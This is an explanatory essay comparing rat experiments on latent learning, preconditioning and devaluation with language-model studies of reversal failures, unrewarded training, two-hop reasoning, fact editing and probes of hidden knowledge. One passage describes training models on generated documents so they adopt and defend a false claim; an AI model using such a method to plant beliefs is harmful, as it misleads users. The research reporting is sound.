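In the maze experiments, the rats' later behaviour is the only evidence that they learned on the days without a food reward. In *Silent learning*, Rossato, Moreno and colleagues (2018) more directly separated storing a memory from retrieving it, by acting on the brain itself.

Researchers trained 16 rats to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. Each session had four trials, and the platform was in a new place every session. A rat starting a new session could only guess that the platform was still where it had last been. The researchers therefore tested its memory of the previous session by measuring where it searched during the first 60 seconds, before it could learn the new location. The rat could learn that location in the remaining trials, and its search at the start of the next session showed whether it had.

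Sessions came in sets of three. Before the middle session, the researchers infused one of three drugs, or a harmless salt solution, into the hippocampus. At the start of that session, they could see whether the rat still remembered the first location. At the start of the last session, which was drug-free, they could see whether it had learned the second location. Each rat went through the procedure with every drug.

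The drugs affect signalling between neurons in different ways. A neuron receives signals at synapses, mostly on branches called dendrites, and fires if enough signals arrive together. Certain patterns of activity strengthen synapses for a long time, a change called long-term potentiation that many neuroscientists consider the basis of memory. Muscimol increases inhibition. D-AP5 blocks the NMDA receptors that trigger the strengthening, and CNQX blocks the AMPA receptors that carry most of the fast signals. Rossato and colleagues measured the drugs' effects on neurons in a separate group of 20 rats.

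| Infusion | Cell firing | Strengthening of synapses | Remembered the first location | Learned the second location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt solution | Normal | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Muscimol, low dose | Almost absent | Intact | No | Yes |
| D-AP5 | Partly reduced | Blocked | Yes | No |
| CNQX | Almost absent | Not tested | No | No |

At the start of the middle session, the rats on muscimol searched all over the pool and spent no more time near the old location than expected by chance. In the next session, with the drug gone, they searched near the location they had learned while drugged. Rossato and colleagues call this silent learning.

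D-AP5 stopped storing and spared retrieving, whereas muscimol did the reverse. This double dissociation rules out the explanation that retrieving is simply more delicate than storing and so fails first under a mild disturbance. Confusion or poor swimming is also unlikely to explain the failure on muscimol, since a confused rat should have had trouble learning the new location too. The rats given muscimol also updated their memory normally. In the last session they preferred the second location to the first, whereas rats that had received D-AP5 or CNQX went back to the first.

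Storage could continue because a synapse can strengthen without the whole cell firing. The muscimol reduced the cells' electrical response to incoming signals by only about 35%, but this was enough to stop nearly all firing. The researchers propose that the signals still reaching the dendrites could strengthen synapses there, and that the pattern of strengthened synapses held the new memory. Retrieval needs the cells to fire because firing is how they pass information to the rest of the brain.

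Two results make it less likely that the drug missed part of the hippocampus and that this part did the learning. D-AP5 and CNQX, which should have spread about as far as muscimol, both prevented learning, and muscimol still reduced firing by about 86% at a point 2.5 mm along the hippocampus from the infusion site. "Silent" is a loose description, though, because about 14% of the firing remained there and the measurements did not come from the rats in the pool.

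Silent learning differs from latent learning in why the animal does not show what it has learned. The late-fed rats could have run well but had little reason to, while the rats in the pool were motivated to find the platform but could not retrieve the memory of where it had been.

### Facts that work in one direction

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that language models learn what helps with the current training task, but mostly fail to learn what the same text implies for a different task later.

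Their main example is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024. A model that has learned in training that "X is Y's son" may be unable to work out that Y is X's parent. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". After training on it, a model can usually answer "Who did Plato teach?" from memory. It can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence is in the prompt. Without the sentence in the prompt, it usually fails at this second question, even though it has stored the fact and can reverse facts of this kind.

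This is less surprising given how models learn. Training on the sentence makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught", but it does not directly train the model to answer "Plato" when asked who taught Aristotle.

Lampinen and colleagues studied the effect under controlled conditions by training small transformers from scratch on artificial data. One dataset had 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite. For example, "dax are fiercer than fep" implies that "fep are meeker than dax". The models were trained on all 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 in the other. The training data therefore contained plenty of evidence about how each relation reverses, but the models got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right.

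A second experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 symbols into other symbols. The training text for each codebook contained its definition once, 64 messages encoded with it, and 64 more that came with the definition. In some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. After training, a model could recite the whole definition of such a codebook and encode messages made of the symbols that had appeared in messages. It could also encode messages made of the other symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but without the definition it scored close to zero on them.

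The study also included a version of the rats' maze, a grid of rooms with 20 objects. In training, an agent had to find 15 of them, and it passed the other 5 many times on the way. When it later had to go to one of these 5, it did much worse than on the 15 training targets. It still scored well above zero, but an agent can find some objects by wandering around.

Models did better when they could guess the answer from associations. For example, a model trained on text saying that many birds have wings and that an eagle is a bird can guess that eagles have wings, even if no text said so. In a more natural set of data with strong associations of this kind, models did fairly well even on reversals. When Lampinen and colleagues made the associations less helpful, performance fell. Associations may also explain some apparent exceptions to their claim. In an earlier study, models were trained on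 documents saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and, separately, on documents saying that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, they sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations may be enough to produce this result, and that success rates in such studies are usually low.

Their proposed remedy resembles episodic memory, the memory for particular events, which in animals depends heavily on the hippocampus. Damage to the hippocampus and surrounding areas impairs latent learning in some experiments but not others. The researchers placed a relevant training document in the models' prompts, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. With the needed fact in the prompt, the models solved most of the reversals and codebook messages. Irrelevant documents alone did not help,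 nor did training on more text at a time.

For the remedy to work well, the models needed practice at using information within a single document, for example from texts that contained a fact and its reversal together. Without such texts, they scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks, even with the right document in the prompt. In the maze, the agents improved but still scored far below their level on familiar targets. The researchers call the method oracle retrieval because they chose the documents. A real system would have to find the right document among millions, perhaps with no indication that one is needed. Adding reversed facts to the training text also works, but requires guessing in advance which facts people will want reversed.

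The result is nearly the opposite of the one with rats. The late-fed rats showed little sign of knowing the maze until that knowledge became useful, and then they used it immediately. The model can recite the codebook but cannot use it for a new purpose. In the terms of research on human memory, the information is available, but only some cues give access to it. The model therefore did learn about the unused symbols, but in a form tied to one use.

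Even this conclusion covers only the model's answers. Reversed facts could in principle leave some trace in the activations without reaching the output. The controls make this less likely by ruling out ignorance of the fact, misunderstanding of the question and inability to reverse a relation, but researchers would still need to examine the activations to check.

The comparison with rats also uses the word "irrelevant" loosely. An unfed rat received no food for learning where the dead ends were. The models, however, received feedback on nearly every token, so training in effect rewarded them for predicting the unused symbols in the codebook definitions, even though those symbols were irrelevant to encoding messages. The agent in one version of the maze also had to learn to reconstruct what it saw.

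### Learning from unmarked answers

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. They trained models first without rewards and then with them, as in the experiment with the late-fed rats, and report that the models show latent learning.

Their method modifies a common procedure called GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, four of them in the mathematics experiments. A program gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The procedure then calculates the advantage of each answer:

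A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r(i) is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the model from changing too fast, training caps how much any one update can gain from raising a token's probability and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model.

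In the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues set the advantage of every answer to 1. Training then encourages whatever the model wrote, right or wrong. They tested six models on six sets of mathematics problems, with these average scores in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
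| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without rewards, and every model scored slightly higher after both phases than after rewarded training alone. Results were more varied on tasks that involve operating a computer or phone. After unrewarded training, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at choosing the right type of action in one test rose from 38.3% to 67.3%, above the 54.7% it reached with rewards throughout. A 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on several tests.

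The main problem for the analogy is that the models' scores rose during the unrewarded phase. The rats' learning was latent because their errors stayed high until food appeared, and only the sudden drop that followed revealed it. Since the models' improvement was already visible, there was no hidden learning for the later rewards to bring out. Learning that shows up at once without rewards is interesting, but it is a different phenomenon from latent learning.

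It is also doubtful that the first phase was free of reward. Every answer was given an advantage of 1, which the procedure might normally give a good answer, so the model was in effect rewarded for everything it wrote. Xiong and colleagues reason that without rewards all answers should count equally, but an advantage of 0 would also treat them equally. The usual formula gives 0 when all rewards are the same, since no answer is then better than the average. With an advantage of 0, the model would have learned nothing from the answers themselves.

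The rats also got new information from the maze on every run. In the mathematics experiments, the models saw the questions and their own answers, but got no feedback on which answers were correct. Training on their own answers plausibly improved their scores by making them better at expressing what they could already do. Before training, Llama 8B solved only 23.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Llama 3B solved 45.6% and Llama 1B solved 26.8%. After unrewarded training, Llama 8B solved 64.4%. The largest model is unlikely to have been the worst at arithmetic, so something else, such as the format of its answers, probably held it back at first. If this explanation is right, unrewarded training removed an obstacle to the models' performance, whereas the rats gained new knowledge during their unfed days.

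Xiong and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the gains. They show that unrewarded training moves the probability of each next token towards

p(new) = min((1 + ε) · p(old), τ · p(ref))

where p(old) is its probability in the model that wrote the answers, p(ref) its probability in the reference model, ε sets the cap, and τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They then prove that the new model is at least as good as the reference model, provided that the better a token is, the more its probability has already risen relative to the reference model. This assumption does most of the work. If the two models start out identical, as they usually do, the formula leaves every probability unchanged. Something else has to push the model away from its starting point, and the proof assumes that the push favours better tokens without explaining why it should.

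The claim that two phases beat one rests on small differences. For Llama 8B, the two-phase model averaged 0.7 points higher than the model with rewards throughout. One of the six problem sets is a competition with 30 problems, and the two-phase model solved two more of them. Those two problems add 1.1 points to its average, so without them it would have scored lower. The two-phase models may also have had more training in total, twice as much if each phase ran for the full 500 steps.

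A closer copy of Tolman and Honzik's experiment would first train a model on text about something, such as the layout of an invented city, while leaving its score on route-finding questions about as low as before. Researchers would then reward this model and a second one, which had never read about the city, for correct routes, while a third kept reading without rewards. This design leaves open what would correspond to the rats' hunger. If there was latent learning, the first model should pull far ahead of the second within the first few rewarded steps, and the third should still do badly. The final scores that Xiong and colleagues compare cannot show this, because a model that learned nothing in the first phase could catch up by the end.

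## Tests of whether separately learned facts are combined

Habits alone could explain how the late-fed rats ran the maze. To rule out habits, researchers need a test in which the animal has never practised the correct response. They can teach an animal two facts at different times, then put it in a situation where it needs both facts to respond correctly. If it does, it must have stored the earlier fact in a form it could use in a way it had not been trained to.

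### A sound, a light and a shock

The psychologist W. J. Brogden introduced the simplest design of this kind, sensory preconditioning, in 1939. An animal first experiences two harmless stimuli together, such as a sound and a light. Next, the light comes with a shock. When the experimenter then plays the sound by itself, the animal reacts with fear, even though the sound has never come with a shock.

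Wong, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, ran a version with 30 rats. Sixteen heard a sound and saw a light immediately afterwards, either 8 or 32 times. The other 14 had the same numbers of sounds and lights, but several minutes apart. A day later, all the rats saw the light four times, each time with a foot shock. Two or three days after that, the researchers presented the sound alone and the light alone, and measured how much the rats froze.

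All groups froze about equally at the light. At the sound, the rats that had experienced the pairings froze more than those that had not, and the gap was wider after 32 pairings than after 8. The unpaired rats served as a control. If frightened rats froze at any stimulus, or if their fear of the light spread to the sound, the unpaired rats would have frozen just as much as the paired rats.

The rats were not rewarded or punished for anything they did in the first stage, so a habit cannot explain the result. They must have stored a link between the sound and the light, but the experiment does not show that the link was more than a plain association.

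*Integrating past experiences* (Leir and Gardner, 2025) describes two ways the rats could have combined what they learned. In mediated learning, the light reminds the rat of the sound during the second stage, and the rat links the remembered sound to the shock. In chaining, the rat combines what it learned only at the test, when the sound reminds it of the light and the light reminds it of the shock.

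To find out which happens, Wong and colleagues interfered with two brain regions. The perirhinal cortex stores the link between sound and light, and the basolateral amygdala is needed for the link between light and shock. In some rats, they destroyed the perirhinal cortex on one side of the brain and temporarily silenced the amygdala on the other, so that neither side had both regions working. They compared these rats with others that had both procedures on the same side, which left both regions working on the other side.

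| When the regions were disconnected | Fear of the sound after 8 pairings | Fear of the sound after 32 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| During the light–shock session | Reduced | Normal |
| During the test | Normal | Reduced |

Fear of the light was normal in every case. The rats therefore seem to have combined the facts during the second stage if they had experienced few pairings, and at the test if they had experienced many. In a drug experiment, the researchers infused D-AP5, which blocks the strengthening of synapses, into the perirhinal cortex before the light–shock session. This reduced fear of the sound only in rats with 8 pairings, which is consistent with the top row of the table.

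Wong and colleagues suggest that after a few pairings each stimulus reminds the rats of the other, whereas after many pairings the rats have learned the order and expect nothing to follow the light. They have not yet tested this by reversing the order. Either way, the rats need the stored link between sound and light. After only 8 pairings, however, a rat already has a link from sound to shock before the test begins, so its freezing does not show that it combines the facts during the test.

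### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

In outcome devaluation, the second fact changes the value of something the animal has been working for. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type for free. They then made one group averse to the food it had earned and a control group averse to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) write in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that Adams and Dickinson created the aversion by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill.

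The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Because no food was delivered, the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, so they had to rely on what they had stored. The controls had also acquired an aversion, but to a different food, and a later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. A general loss of appetite therefore does not explain the difference.

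The rats pressed the lever less after their illness, which suggests that they had stored which food the lever produced and combined this with the food's new value. If reward had only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, the illness would not have weakened that link.

The effect often disappears after long training. Rats that have pressed a lever for many sessions may keep pressing after the food has become aversive, which psychologists call a habit. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats adjusted to devaluation in the middle of training, but not at the beginning or late on. The food schedule also matters. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, extensively trained rats still adjusted if a press could earn food every 90 seconds on average, but not if it could do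 so every 15 seconds. The rats on the faster schedule also got more food in total, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effect of reinforcement rate from that of total food.

An experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows why a rat that keeps pressing a lever may still have information about what the lever produces. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which the actions earned sucrose, half of the rats immediately received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. The other half received it six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sucrose.

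The next day, the rats were tested without any sucrose. The second action was less frequent in the rats that had been injected immediately than in the others, but the first was just as frequent. A test of the first action alone would have missed what they had learned about the sucrose. In a follow-up experiment, rats performed the first action less if they had tasted the sucrose again after their illness. So the rats already had the aversion, but it did not affect the first action until they had experienced it.

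A failure can also mean that the devaluation did not work. In several studies of people, participants learned to press keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were supposedly full. Most kept pressing for that snack, even after only one day of training, and some researchers concluded that they had already formed habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later.

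They repeated the task with 107 students and replaced the snacks with money, so that devaluation turned one of the rewards into a loss. Most students now adjusted their behaviour, whether they had trained for one day or three. Students who had misunderstood the change were more likely to continue as before. A reanalysis of two earlier studies also found that apparent habits were more common among people for whom the devaluation had been less effective. Researchers therefore have to check that a person has learned both facts before concluding that the person cannot combine them.

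### Covered lights and covered feeders

Preconditioning and devaluation experiments show that an animal stores and uses information, but they do not test whether that information can be wrong. Experiments in which researchers hide something from the animal come closer. In *Rats Distinguish Between Absence of Events and Lack of Information* (Blaisdell, Leising and colleagues, 2009), rats first learned that a sound came before a light, then that the light came before sucrose. When they later heard the sound, they looked for sucrose more than they did after a control sound, but only if the researchers had removed the light bulb. With the bulb in place but unlit, the rats could see that the expected light had not come on.

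In *Imagine That! Cue-Evoked Representations Guide Rat Behavior During Ambiguous Situations* (Fast, Biedermann and Blaisdell, 2016), rats first learned to expect sucrose after a click and a light together. When the click came alone and the rats could see that the bulb was dark, they poked their noses into the feeder less. When a metal plate covered the bulb, they responded almost as much as they did to the click and light together. The rats may have kept the light in mind because they couldn't see that it was off. But Dwyer and Burgess had proposed a simpler explanation for similar results, in which rats that have often seen a dark bulb while no food came may take it as a sign that none will come. On this account, the plate only hid that sign.

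Fast and colleagues designed a second experiment to separate these explanations. Over about 40 sessions, 22 rats learned that a tone led to sucrose unless a light came on with it. A click also led to sucrose and never occurred with the light. The rats then heard the tone and the click with the bulb either visible but unlit, or covered.

If the sight of the dark bulb had become a sign of food, covering the bulb should have reduced the response to both sounds. If the tone reminded the rats of the light, covering the bulb should have reduced only the response to the tone, because the rats had never experienced the click with the light. Only the response to the tone fell.

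This is good evidence against the idea that the dark bulb had a fixed value. A more flexible associative explanation might still work, because the state of the bulb mattered only when the tone was on. The rats could have learned "tone with dark bulb" as a single signal, and the plate could have disrupted it. If Fast and colleagues are right, though, the result is close to a case of misrepresentation, because the rats acted as if the light behind the plate was on when it was off.

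Waldmann, Schmid and colleagues (2012), in *Rats distinguish between absence of events and lack of evidence*, hid the food rather than the signal. Sixteen rats learned that a light was followed by sucrose, delivered to a feeder in a small cup. For the next three days the cup was empty. Half of the rats could check the feeder, while a metal plate covered it for the other half. When all the rats could reach the feeder again, those that had been unable to check it searched it far more during the light. Their score in the first test session was about 27 above baseline, compared with 10 for the others.

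Waldmann and colleagues concluded that the rats distinguished between finding no sucrose and being unable to look. But the plate had also changed the rats' surroundings, and a response that has faded in one setting often returns in another. So in a further experiment, the researchers placed the same plate beside the feeder for some rats. These rats reduced their searching as much as rats that had never seen the plate, so the plate's presence alone was not enough to produce the effect.

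The plate had another effect, which Waldmann later investigated with Dominic Dwyer, a critic of the covered-bulb experiments. During the test, the empty dipper still rose after every light. Rats that had been able to check the feeder had seen it rise empty many times. For the other rats, the dipper had only ever brought sucrose, so the sight of it could have been rewarding enough to make them search again.

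Gasalla, Figueroa and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Information (Not) Given*, reproduced the original result in two experiments, but only when the dipper moved during the test. When it stayed still, they found no difference between rats that had faced a covered feeder and rats that had not. Whether the dipper had moved behind the plate earlier made little difference. They also found no difference between the two groups on the first test trial, when the rats responded to the light before the dipper could move.

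Gasalla and colleagues consider the question undecided, because rats might have learned that the light causes sucrose by way of the dipper, and would then have no reason to search when the dipper does not move. But this explanation does not easily account for the first trial, when the rats had no evidence of a problem with the dipper. Those that still believed sucrose was there should already have searched more. This comparison was unplanned and involved only 32 rats, but it favours the simpler associative explanation. The objection concerns covered feeders, so it does not affect the second experiment with the covered bulb.

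### Two facts from separate documents

The closest equivalent of sensory preconditioning in language models is to train a model on one document saying that Mara's husband is Ivo and another saying that Ivo was born in Lisbon, then ask it where Mara's husband was born. The model must answer immediately, because writing "Mara's husband is Ivo" first would put the name in the text and let it recall one fact at a time.

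In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) tested whether models could combine separately learned facts about invented people. The models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could combine them when allowed to write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance when the two facts came from separate documents, but they could combine the facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

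These comparisons make the failure easier to interpret than most failures in animals. The models had stored both facts and interpreted the question correctly, but they could not use one stored fact to look up another in a single step. The order of the layers may explain this. Earlier layers have to identify the husband as Ivo before later layers can find Ivo's birthplace. If training has stored the birthplace only in the earlier layers, the name becomes available too late to look it up. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then processes it from the first layer.

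However, the same models sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other had been learned in pretraining. They can therefore combine some facts without writing out the steps, even though they failed with two invented facts. Facts from pretraining usually appear in many texts and wordings, so the models may store them in a more usable form than facts learned during a short period of additional training.

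Tests with real facts have a different weakness, because the answer to the combined question may appear in the model's training data. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) removed questions that a model could answer this way. Success depended heavily on the type of intermediate answer. The best models combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they could recall separately when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

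Newer models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of such two-step questions and about 34% of three-step questions. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered about 10% of the two-step questions correctly. Few texts are likely to state the answers to such odd combinations, so these results are good evidence that the models combined the facts internally. Swapping the intermediate concept inside the model would test this more directly.

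A model can also combine facts during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained models on the distances between known cities and one that appeared only as a code number. No single document was enough to identify it. Afterwards, a model could often say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without written reasoning and without any of the distances in the prompt. Results were less reliable with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

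This resembles mediated learning more than chaining. Training on each distance changes how the model processes the code number, and by the end of training the code number may already work much like the name "Paris". In the example of Mara's husband, training need not link Mara to Lisbon, so the model must connect the two facts when it answers. A model may therefore be good at one kind of combination and bad at the other, although both are usually called "out-of-context reasoning", which means using facts that are not in the prompt.

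### Changing one fact and checking the rest

The counterpart of devaluation is to change one fact that a model has stored and test whether its answers about related facts change to match. Suppose researchers edit a model's weights so that it answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. If the model uses a single stored location, its other answers should now place the tower in Italy and within walking distance of the Colosseum. Its answer about the tower's height should stay the same.

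Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The editing methods of the time often changed the answer to the original question but did not consistently change the answers that followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. The models could therefore work out many of the consequences, and the failures came at least partly from how the edits had stored the new fact.

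Some edits may not have worked in the first place. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that earlier tests made editing look too successful. Those tests fed the model the correct answer token by token as it responded, and cut the answer off at the right length. When the models had to write their own answers, the success rate was 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% in earlier studies. If a model does not give the new fact when asked directly, its unchanged answers about the consequences do not show whether it can combine facts.

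Even a successful edit can leave the consequences unchanged, because the model may have stored them separately. Many texts say that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and a model that has learned this directly need not infer it from the city. Its answer would then resemble an overtrained rat's lever pressing, which no longer depends on the value of the food. So a failed ripple test shows only that this answer did not depend on the part that the researchers changed, and the model may still represent the tower's location.

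How researchers introduce a new fact also matters. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared direct edits with training on many generated documents that all present a false claim as true. The direct edits remained shallow. After training on the documents, models often applied the claim in related tasks, including estimates several steps removed from it, and defended it when challenged. Probes also showed that the models' activations for many of these claims resembled those for true ones. Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

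These results weaken any general conclusion from the early ripple tests. A model can store a new fact in a form that lets it answer questions about the fact's consequences, but a method that changes one answer may not store the fact in that form. Similarly, the rats in the two-action experiment did not apply their new aversion to the first action until they had tasted the sucrose again.

### Learning a new task about the same world

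The tests described so far concern particular facts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed a behavioural test for a whole world model, meaning a representation of the states that a system's data come from and the rules that connect those states. The test examines a model's inductive bias, the way it extends a few examples to new cases.

Vafa and colleagues first train a model to predict sequences, such as moves in a game. They then train it briefly on a small new task in which the right answer depends only on the state of the world. In Othello, the answer could be any property of the board. If the model builds on a representation of the board, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and be able to give different answers for lists that lead to different positions. The researchers repeat this with many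 small tasks and measure both tendencies, without looking at the model's activations.

In one example, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets, which follow from the masses and distances by Newton's law, but it did poorly. When they looked for a formula that described its predictions, they found one that made no physical sense and changed with each sample of solar systems. Several large language models given examples of forces in their prompts also failed to find Newton's law.

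Models trained on Othello tended to confuse different boards if the same next moves were legal on both. To predict moves, a model only needs to represent which moves are legal, so training does little to make it distinguish such boards. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that changing the board inside an Othello model changes the moves it predicts, because the intervention tests whether the model uses the board for the task it has already learned, while the inductive-bias test measures whether it builds on the board when it learns something else.

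A model could therefore fail the test even if it stores a representation of the board, because new learning may not draw on that representation. The failure could also depend on how the researchers carried out the extra training, since a few examples may change whichever features are easiest to adjust. Passing the test would be stronger evidence, especially if the model passed on many tasks unrelated to predicting the next move. Memorised games alone would not lead the model to treat two different sequences of moves alike when they produce the same board.

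## Comparing what can be decoded inside a model with what it answers

A probe sometimes recovers the right answer from a model's activations when the model itself gives the wrong one. Concluding that the model knew the right answer requires caution, for the same reasons that neuroscientists are cautious about drawing such conclusions from brain recordings.

### Encoding and readout in the brain

A neuron may fire both earlier and more often for one stimulus than for another. An experimenter can then decode the stimulus from either the timing or the number of the neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes. The animal may use only the number. Timing relative to the start of the stimulus is useful only to a brain region that can detect when the stimulus started. The experimenter can measure this with a clock, but the region may have no equivalent.

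In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proposed looking for features of neural activity that carry information about the stimulus and that the animal also uses to choose its action. Checking these two properties separately is not enough. In one of their examples, two neurons both fire early for a green light and late for a blue one, so the sum of their firing times reveals the colour. But the rest of the brain has no record of when the light came on and can only use the difference between the firing times, which depends on which neuron fired first. The firing times therefore predict both the colour and the animal's choice, even though the choice is unrelated to the colour.

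To catch such cases, the researchers compare the decoder with the animal on each trial. Their simplest measure is the share of trials on which both are right. Suppose the decoder is right on 80% of trials and the animal on 75%. If their successes are unrelated, both will be right on about 60% of trials (0.8 × 0.75). If both are right on 72%, the animal tends to succeed when the neural signal is accurate, as it should if it relies on that signal.

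Even this measure can mislead, because an unused signal may rise and fall together with the one the animal uses. Panzeri and colleagues therefore want an intervention as well. They describe an experiment by O'Connor and others in which mice used their whiskers to locate a pole. Both the rate and the timing of spikes predicted the pole's location and the mice's choices. The researchers then used light to make the neurons fire as the whiskers moved. The extra spikes were enough to make mice respond as if they had touched a pole that was not there, but giving the spikes informative timing made no further difference, so the mice apparently did not use timing. Timing may matter in other tasks. When rats had to tell textures apart, spike timing predicted their choices better than spike counts did, although nobody had yet tested this by intervention.

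### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models encode more facts than their outputs express. A single answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, because it depends on the decoding rule and may be a lucky guess. The researchers instead gathered many candidate answers to each question, scored each candidate, and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one:

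K(q) = (1 / |Ω|) · Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

Here Ω is the set of all pairs (a, b) where a is a correct answer to question q and b is an incorrect one. S is the scoring method, and the bracket equals 1 if a scores higher than b and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is which city the Empire State Building is in. There are three correct answers (New York City, New York, NYC) and four incorrect ones (Chicago, Boston, Albany, Newark), which makes 12 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. A scoring method ranks them, from highest to lowest, as New York City, Chicago, New York, Boston, Albany, NYC, Newark. "New York City" ranks above all four incorrect answers, "New York" above three and "NYC" above one. The method therefore orders 8 of the 12 pairs correctly, so K is 0.67, even though the top answer is correct. K reaches 1 only if all three names for New York rank above every other city.

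The definition works with any scoring method, so researchers can compare a model's internals with its output on the same scale. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores based on token probabilities: the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked to judge whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations as it processes the question and a candidate answer. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

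The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions that asked who a person was married to, who made a product, which label a musician recorded for, or who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them against the correct answer. The probe had a higher K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

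One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the "True" score did so in five, and the probe in all eight.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, so the researchers added the right answer to the candidates. For 9% of the questions, the probe then ranked the right answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced it in any sample. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to a word on the tip of the tongue.

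The advantage is smaller when the probe is used to choose an answer. The models' greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and picking the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. When the right answer was always among the candidates, the figure was 32.0%. Ranking most pairs correctly is therefore much easier than ranking a right answer first.

The comparison also favours the probe in some ways. The probe was trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the external scores had no such training. A trained combination of token probabilities might narrow the gap. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three. Finally, the added answers came from a database and the incorrect ones came from the model, so the probe could have picked up a difference in style. This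 concern is serious because later work found that features of the answer's text can match the performance of such probes.

### Right answers that a model rarely gives

An earlier study found single cases of the same kind. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked a version of Mistral 7B which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. In 30 samples, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", which is correct, once. A probe trained to detect errors picked "Blaenavon".

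The researchers grouped trivia questions like this one, on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half of the time and the right answer at least once. The model's greedy answer was right on 11% of them and a random pick from the 30 samples on 15%, but the probe's pick was right on 53%. Over all the trivia questions, the probe raised accuracy only from 63% to 71%. On questions that the model mostly got right, its most frequent answer was correct 99% of the time, compared with 89% for the probe's pick. The most frequent answer does well there almost by definition, because the researchers sorted the questions by how often each answer appeared. The probe is thus most useful on questions where the model's usual answer is wrong, and it can lower accuracy on others.

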